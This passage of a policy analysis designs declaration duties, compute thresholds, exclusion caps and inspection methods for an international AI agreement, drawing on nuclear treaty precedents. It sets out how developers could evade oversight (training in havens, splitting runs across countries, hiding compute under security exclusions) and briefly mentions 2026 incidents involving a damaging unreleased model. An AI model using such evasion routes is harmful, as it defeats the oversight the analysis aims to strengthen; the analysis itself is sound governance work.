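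These rules make the full duty the default, and a weaker party has to explain why it does less instead of a stronger party being asked to do more. Under an AI agreement modelled on them, Kenya would have to make the same kind of declaration as the United States, but it could take more time and give less detail if it explained why it needed to. The duties would be unequal in practice, but the agreement would not need a list of leading powers, which could go out of date.

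### Domestic laws that single out large developers

Some jurisdictions already ask more of the largest AI developers.

| Law | Who has the heavier duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which the law presumes to pose a "systemic risk" | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models |
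| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, in force from January 2027 | The same two thresholds as California | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours |

The European rule is based only on danger and uses compute as a proxy for it. The American states also consider revenue, and therefore ability to pay, so a small company has lighter duties than a large one that trains the same very large model. Of these rules, California's duty on internal use is the closest to what is needed after the incidents of 2026, because it covers models that a company has not released.

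None of the three laws treats companies differently by nationality. A Japanese developer that sells a model above the threshold in Europe has the same duties as an American one. This makes the laws easier to defend than a treaty that names two countries. But they are also weaker precedents for such a treaty, because a legislature can impose duties on a company that objects, while no one can impose a treaty on the United States.

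These laws are also weak evidence of what the federal government would accept. A 2023 federal order required American developers to report training runs above a compute threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the European rule and the former American order also relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. A treaty that copied the thresholds without adding inspections would have the same weakness.

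### Would the leaders refuse heavier duties?

A leading power that turned down equal duties would presumably turn down heavier ones too. The climate talks give grounds for this worry. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound developed countries to limit their emissions without new commitments from developing countries over the same period. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, set emission limits only for developed countries. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

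Kyoto imposed both emissions limits and reporting duties, and the limits were the expensive part. The Senate had accepted the unequal reporting rules of 1992 without much trouble. A leading power might therefore accept heavier declaration duties if the limits were equal. Equal treatment would not guarantee participation, however, since the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 despite its common rules.

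Leaders have sometimes accepted unnecessary duties because they wanted something from other states. President Johnson offered to accept safeguards in 1967 to help bring West Germany and Japan into the NPT. Washington might open its own data centers to inspectors if it wanted other countries to stop training dangerous models or to keep track of their chips.

Some of the companies favour outside checks. Anthropic, in its assessment of the four incidents, says it supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing the development of frontier AI. Such support might lower domestic resistance to heavier duties. But companies do not sign treaties, and they may be less keen on inspections of their own laboratories than on verification in general.

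### What a fuller declaration gives away

A longer declaration contains more information that a rival or thief could use, and a heavier tier would collect it from the laboratories with the most valuable secrets. METR's 2026 arrangements with Anthropic are a small trial of how to manage this risk.

Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview staff to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

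ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Both reasons may be sincere, but they justify exactly the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell from the redactions which reason was behind them. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

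The outside check was still worth having. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Without METR's access, the public would have had only Anthropic's view of its models.

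An inspectorate could work in a similar way, with a few cleared inspectors seeing the full declaration and other parties getting the inspectors' conclusions. That would address much of the worry about rivals, but the inspectorate would be a very attractive target for thieves because it would hold secrets from every leading laboratory. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive material at the laboratory and leaving it there, as METR's staff did part of their work on OpenAI's premises.

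Relying on invitations is also a problem. METR admits that, while editing its report on the OpenAI incident, it was aware that a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions, but a treaty right of access would spare inspectors that worry.

### Havens

If only the leading states have strict duties, developers can take restricted work somewhere else. Suppose that only those states must report training runs in advance, and that another party has a data center with 5,000 H100 chips. At half their peak speed, these chips perform about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days:

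10^25 ÷ (6.4 × 10^24) ≈ 1.6 periods of 30 days, or about 47 days

In under seven weeks, a company could train a model large enough for the EU to presume it poses a systemic risk, in a country that had not promised to report anything. Companies already rent chips across borders on a large scale, so the company would not have to build the data center itself.

They could also split the work. A run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP spread evenly over three countries would look to each government like a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that developers may avoid thresholds by distributing training this way, or by training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

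One answer is to make the duty follow the developer. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state is responsible for nuclear material under its control anywhere in the world, and the United States could similarly report what American companies train in Malaysia. This would cover today's largest developers fairly well, but not a Malaysian company that rented American chips or a group of researchers who left California and founded a company abroad.

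Another answer is to apply the rules to any model sold in a territory, wherever the developer trained it, as the EU does. But a company can keep a model for its own use. Such a rule would not have covered OpenAI's research model, which did more damage than most released models have.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global registry of chips and tamper-proof caps, built into the hardware, that would stop a training run at a set size. These controls would apply wherever the chips are, so a cap would work the same in Malaysia as in California. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

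Until then, the most practical protection is a minimum duty for every party to report its large data centers and any training run above a certain size. A developer that moved abroad would then still appear in some party's declaration. The leaders could have further duties, such as outside reviews of their internal models. The shared minimum makes the haven objection much less serious, but it also means that the ordinary parties' duties cannot be very light.

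### Are heavier duties legitimate?

The four tests of legitimacy (consent, a public reason, benefit to the parties with heavier duties, and a way to revise the inequality) apply whether powerful states have heavier duties or lighter ones. An AI agreement could be unfair to powerful states, although treaties are less often unfair to them than to weaker ones. For example, governments that wanted to catch up in AI might use safety as a pretext to vote for the United States and China to hand over their code and data.

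Consent is the easiest test to meet. The United States can stay out of an AI agreement and keep its chips, so its signature would be good evidence that it found the terms acceptable. That evidence would be weaker if a future president could not easily withdraw from the agreement.

Each extra duty needs a public reason that supports that particular duty. The danger shown by the incidents of 2026 would justify asking the leading states to declare tests on powerful unreleased models and to report break-ins quickly, but not to disclose how they trained those models, because that would help others build them. The leading states' ability to pay justifies asking them to contribute more to the budget. Neither reason justifies a duty whose main effect is to slow the leaders so that others can overtake them, unless the parties have openly agreed that this is the purpose.

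Whether the leaders would benefit depends on whether both take part. If China also declares its large training runs, the United States gets information it badly wants and could otherwise get only through its intelligence services. If China instead gets the lighter duties of a smaller power, the United States gives much more than it receives. It would then be better off with a more equal agreement, and could reasonably say so.

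Heavier duties also need a way to end or to pass to other states. If OpenAI is right that other models will soon catch up, the danger that justifies these duties could spread well beyond the United States and China before the two countries' first declarations are due.

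## How could unequal duties be written, and what would each party declare?

An agreement can assign a duty by status, naming the states that owe it. It can set a threshold, so that a state or company owes the duty once it has enough chips or starts a large enough training run. It can also attach the duty to an activity, such as exporting chips. The nuclear arrangements combine status (the NPT's two classes) with activity (the partner condition), while the AI laws that single out large developers use thresholds.

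### Status, threshold or activity

For a duty to declare large data centers, a status clause might read: "The states listed in Annex 1 shall declare every data center on their territory." A threshold clause would make each party declare any data center with more than, for example, 10,000 H100-equivalents. An activity clause would cover only data centers that do work for customers in another country.

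The status clause is the simplest to apply, since nobody has to count chips to know which states it binds. The threshold clause applies one rule to everybody but still gives most of the work to the largest holders, and it binds a newcomer once its holdings pass the threshold. However, its effect depends heavily on where the threshold is set.

If a treaty sets a declaration threshold in operations per second, it would have to specify the number format, because a chip's speed depends on it. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recounts. Reaching that speed takes roughly 101,000 H100 chips at their peak in a 16-bit format, but roughly 51,000 in an 8-bit format, in which each chip is about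 twice as fast.

Thresholds for training runs have a bigger problem, because developers keep learning to do more with less computation. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the European threshold of 10^25. GPT-4 scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 140, though its training took less than half the threshold. In a later edition of the index, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, scores almost the same as GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that training the DeepSeek model took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, and that training GPT-5 took nearly seven times as much.

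The GPT-5 figure is speculative, and the DeepSeek figure is so close to the threshold that the true value could be above it. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Still, a threshold that covers GPT-4 now excludes some much more capable models. A threshold based on chips held has an advantage here, because a state with a million chips has great capacity whatever methods its developers use.

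An activity clause must specify whose activity counts, though it needs no list or number. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A declaration that covered only owners would therefore barely mention two of the most important developers. A useful clause would also require owners to name their large customers.

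Cloud providers could do much of this from their billing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A customer could still escape notice by splitting the work between providers, unless those providers shared their figures.

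### India and the closed list

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. When the United States wanted to trade nuclear technology with India, governments had to negotiate a separate arrangement between 2005 and 2008.

*Legal aspects of the Indian–US Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*, by Ahlström, summarises India's part of the 2005 bargain as essentially a pledge to prevent nuclear weapons from spreading to non-nuclear-weapon states. India's Additional Protocol, in force since July 2014, requires little beyond that. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol* (2014), India must report exports to non-nuclear-weapon states of more than 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium a year. Of the 30 reporting duties the panel counted in the model text, this seemed to be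 the only new one India had accepted. The James Martin Center describes the duty slightly more broadly, as covering nuclear-related exports, and notes that the protocol gives inspectors no complementary access.

In a 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later published, the American ambassador to the IAEA, Gregory Schulte, reported that the draft did not go as far as even the Russian and Chinese protocols. He added that IAEA officials thought it set a bad precedent for Pakistan and Brazil.

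India also decides which facilities to offer for safeguards, as the IAEA's *Addition to the List of Facilities Subject to Safeguards Under the Agreement* confirms. In 2014 the International Panel on Fissile Materials expected eight of India's power reactors to remain outside safeguards. Together they could produce about 1,250 kilograms of reactor-grade plutonium a year. India kept its enrichment and reprocessing plants outside safeguards too.

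The closed list therefore neither kept India from acquiring nuclear weapons nor brought it under the rules for states that have them. The supplier countries made the bargain worse by changing their trade policy before India's Additional Protocol was final. According to *India NSG Exemption* (2008), they adopted the new policy on the basis of several Indian commitments, including one to sign a protocol. Schulte was still reporting on a draft of it the following year. If the suppliers had made trade conditional on particular declarations, India would have had a reason to accept more of them.

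There is still a good argument for closing the list. If the NPT had recognised every state that tested a device, it would have rewarded testing. Likewise, if an AI non-proliferation agreement let only the leaders train advanced models, an open list would encourage other states to build up quickly and claim a place on it. The argument does not apply to a development limit or a safety-standards agreement, where a place on the list would bring extra work and no privilege, so states would have no reason to race for one.

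So far, the feared precedent has not spread. In October 2024 the James Martin Center listed Pakistan and Brazil among the states that had not begun to negotiate a protocol. Even so, the parties to an AI agreement with a closed list would have to bargain with each latecomer separately, as the suppliers did with India.

### How quickly leadership changes

The leading AI model changes far more often than the membership of any treaty. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes at the top since February 2024 and a median stay of about seven weeks. These figures count models, and a company's new model may replace its own older one, so the lead among companies could be somewhat steadier. Even so, a treaty that named the leading developers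 would probably be out of date before it came into force.

The ranking of states has changed much less. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A list of leading states drawn up in 2023 would have needed no correction by January 2026. This gives some support for a status clause over a few years, but the NPT's list has lasted for more than half a century.

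A lead of a few months also doesn't keep a capability in one country. According to Epoch AI, the best models that anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

The nuclear timetable, under which a report can arrive 16 months after the work, is therefore much too slow. If a state reported a closed model on that schedule, a downloadable equivalent might already have been available for about a year. States would have to declare training runs before they start, or within days. A yearly report would still be enough for data centers, which take longer to build and don't move.

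### Four parties, three rules

How much an inspectorate learns depends heavily on how the drafters write the declaration duty. Suppose the four parties to an agreement have 10 million equally powerful chips between them: A has 6 million, B has 2.5 million, C has 1 million and D has 0.5 million.

Under the first rule, A and B declare only the chips they use with foreign partners, which are 5 percent of their total, while C and D declare all their chips. Under the second, all four declare all their chips, but A and B may exclude 10 percent for national security. Under the third, all four declare only large clusters, which contain 90 percent of A's and B's chips, 60 percent of C's and 20 percent of D's.

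| Rule | A declares | B declares | C declares | D declares | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner use only for A and B | 300,000 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 19.25 percent |
| Everything, with a 10 percent exclusion for A and B | 5,400,000 | 2,250,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 91.5 percent |
| Large clusters only | 5,400,000 | 2,250,000 | 600,000 | 100,000 | 83.5 percent |

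The partner rule has an odd result: C declares more than three times as many chips as A, though it has a sixth as many. The total declared would stay low even if A and B used well over 5 percent of their chips with partners. If they used 20 percent that way, the share declared would still be only 32 percent, and they would have to use about 41 percent for it to reach half.

An inspectorate might learn more from public research than from declarations like these. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI's data-center records covered about 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, though no treaty required anyone to supply that information. The researchers had looked for the largest sites first.

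The second rule covers the most chips, but only if A and B exclude no more than 10 percent of theirs. Each further percentage point they exclude lowers the share of all chips covered by 0.85 points. If the exclusion has no limit and they apply it to all their chips, the share falls to 15 percent, lower than under the partner rule.

The third rule covers less than the second, but the chips it misses are less worrying. A and B leave 850,000 chips undeclared under either rule. Under the second, they choose which chips to leave out and could pick those in their largest and best-connected data centers. Under the third, the undeclared chips are all in small clusters, which are much harder to use for one very large training run. The third rule also saves D a good deal of paperwork without putting it in a separate class.

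### What the exclusion could hide

Suppose that A and B put all 850,000 excluded chips to work on training for 90 days. A reasonable figure for useful work is 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, about 40 percent of an H100's 16-bit peak and a fifth of its 8-bit rating. Ninety days are 7.776 × 10^6 seconds, so:

850,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 2.6 × 10^27 operations

The largest training run with a published estimate is for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The excluded chips could do more than five times as much computation. They could do about 270 times as much as was used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the newest models with a published estimate.

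Both comparisons probably overstate how large the hidden run would be relative to the newest American models. Companies often keep their training figures secret, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative points out in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Epoch AI finds that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued from Grok 4, the largest run of July 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, almost exactly the amount the exclusion could hide.

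The trend also may not have continued. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a researcher as saying it would have been "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to commit about half its chips to one training run for three months, because the company needed them to serve users and run experiments. A government's excluded chips don't serve paying customers, though the government would presumably use them for other work.

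If A and B are rivals, they are also unlikely to pool their secret chips. A's 600,000 chips could perform about 1.9 × 10^27 operations in the 90 days, and B's 250,000 could perform about 7.8 × 10^26. Each total is more than the estimate for Grok 4. An agreement that covered 91.5 percent of all chips could therefore still let each leader secretly train a model on the scale of the largest known run.

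### A common core and a cap

The simplest way to narrow the gap is to expand the shared minimum, which guards against havens, into a common core of declarations. Every party would declare its total number of chips, its chip exports and its large foreign customers, as well as its large clusters and training runs. A national total reveals very little, but it lets inspectors subtract the chips a state has declared at each site and see how many remain. The agreement could forbid reservations to the core, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its articles, so that parties could not choose their own duties as the five nuclear-weapon states did.

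A cap would limit how much a party can exclude. A percentage cap appeals because it sounds equal, but it would let the largest holder exclude the most chips. The number a party could exclude would also rise as its holdings grew. Epoch AI estimated in its *Data Insights* in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. If A's holdings grew at that rate, a 10 percent exclusion would go from 600,000 chips to about 2 million in a year.

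The alternative is to start from the run that the parties want to prevent. At the same useful speed, the number of chips that could perform 10^26 operations in a full year is:

10^26 ÷ ((4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds)) ≈ 7,900

A cap of 7,900 chips for each party would hold secret training below the threshold in California's law. The cap would have to be about 790 chips for the European threshold and about 79 for the ban in MIRI's draft treaty. A military that uses AI seriously would want far more chips than any of these caps would allow. The American protocol has no cap, and a government used to deciding alone what to exclude would resist a cap of several thousand chips.

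### Managed access instead of exclusion

A party could have a larger allowance if it gave inspectors some access to the excluded sites. Under managed access, a government could declare that a military data center exists and how many chips it has, but hide what those chips are computing.

A would reveal little by admitting that a large site exists. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so A's 600,000 excluded chips would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling. Infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

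Inspectors could then use sealed power meters to put an upper limit on how much computing the site had done. The readings would not show whether the site was training AI or simulating weather, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has published false-positive rates for detecting training by its power use. Software that also uses network and processor activity has identified AI training correctly 95 percent of the time, but in settings where nobody was trying to disguise it. The H100 chip already has counters that record its operations, but inspectors could not rely on them in a secret site because they are read through the chip's firmware and were not designed to resist tampering.

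Checking the cables may be more practical. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, which is why the American order of 2023 included a networking speed in its definition of a large cluster. An agreement could let A exclude 600,000 chips if it kept them in small groups without fast links between the groups. Inspectors could look at the wiring, and confirm that it stayed the same, without reading any data. But some military work also needs large connected clusters, and the permitted group size would have to shrink over time as developers get better at training over slow connections.

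Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring connected clusters with devices that both sides have examined and that intercept the traffic between chips to compare it with the declared use. The strongest versions would need new hardware, and a military would have to trust that the device did not copy its secrets. Until such devices exist, a large connected cluster would have to count against the small cap or come under ordinary inspection.

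### Starting at the same time

The five nuclear-weapon states promised in 1997 to act in parallel but set no dates, and China's protocol took effect nearly seven years before the American one. In an AI agreement, a similar gap would greatly benefit the party that ratified last, because it could read the others' declarations before it had to make any of its own.

An entry-into-force clause can prevent this. One version names the states that must ratify before anyone is bound. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44, and thirty years later it is still not in force because several of them have not ratified. A list of two would carry less risk, but either state could still delay the agreement indefinitely.

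A threshold could also determine when the agreement takes effect. The Paris Agreement came into force once 55 parties with 55 percent of the world's emissions had joined. The AI agreement could take effect once parties with 80 percent of all chips have ratified it. In the example, this clause would require both leaders, A and B, to ratify without naming them, because the other parties have only 75 percent without B and 40 percent without A. C and D could not delay the agreement, since A and B together have 85 percent.

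Someone would have to estimate the holdings before the first declarations arrive, and current estimates for China are uncertain by a factor of up to ten. The negotiators would need to agree on a table of these estimates and attach it to the agreement. Errors in the table would do little harm if it were used only to decide when the agreement takes effect.

The same clause could let C and D suspend their declarations if A or B stopped making theirs. That would protect the smaller parties, but one government's withdrawal could then end the whole exchange, as happened between Russia and the United States under New START. A six-month delay before suspension would give the parties some time to resolve the problem.

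### Review with a default

The NPT's parties review the treaty every five years. If the world's AI computing capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 380-fold between two review conferences, and a cluster that was remarkable at the first would be ordinary by the second. The numbers in an AI agreement would therefore need review at least once a year. The list of states in a higher tier could be reviewed less often, because states' relative positions change slowly.

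Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time is less clear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold tenfold to 10^26 and to review it regularly. Raising it keeps the paperwork manageable as large runs become common. But if developers can reach a dangerous capability with less computation each year, a higher threshold lets more dangerous models through. A safety-standards agreement could raise the threshold and add capability tests for models below it, while an agreement to limit development would probably have to lower the threshold.

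The EU's law allows such changes but has no formula for them, so each update needs a new decision. In an international agreement, any party that preferred the old number could then block an update. A safer clause would let a technical body's proposed figure take effect on a fixed date unless the parties agreed on a different figure.

An exclusion could likewise lapse after three years unless the parties without one voted to renew it. A and B would then have to keep persuading the others that they still needed it. The leaders would dislike this and might accept it only for the part of the exclusion above the cap.

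### What each party would declare

The table shows how these clauses would work together for the four parties. It assumes that a party with more than 15 percent of the declared chips enters the higher tier, where it must report powerful unreleased models and let outsiders test them.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National total | 6,000,000 | 2,500,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Chips declared site by site, in large clusters | 5,400,000 | 2,250,000 | 600,000 | 100,000 |
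| Chips declared only as part of the total | 600,000 | 250,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Chips it may keep out of all declarations | 7,900 | 7,900 | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| Exports, large foreign customers and large training runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports and outside tests of unreleased models | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If every party used its full allowance, 31,600 chips would go undeclared, or about 0.3 percent of the total. The 10 percent exclusion would leave 850,000 undeclared. D's task is much easier than A's only because D has fewer chips and hardly any large clusters. If A and B want more secrecy for military sites, they could keep the work done there secret while accepting meters and limits on wiring.

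These figures would still depend on honest reporting. C would also have a reason to rent chips abroad to stay just below 15 percent, so the agreement should count the chips that a party's companies use in other countries.

A newcomer could change tiers without anyone amending the text, which India cannot do under the NPT. If D doubled its holdings every seven months while the others' holdings stayed the same, its share would pass 15 percent after about a year and it would take on the higher duties. If all four grew at the same rate, none of them would change tiers.
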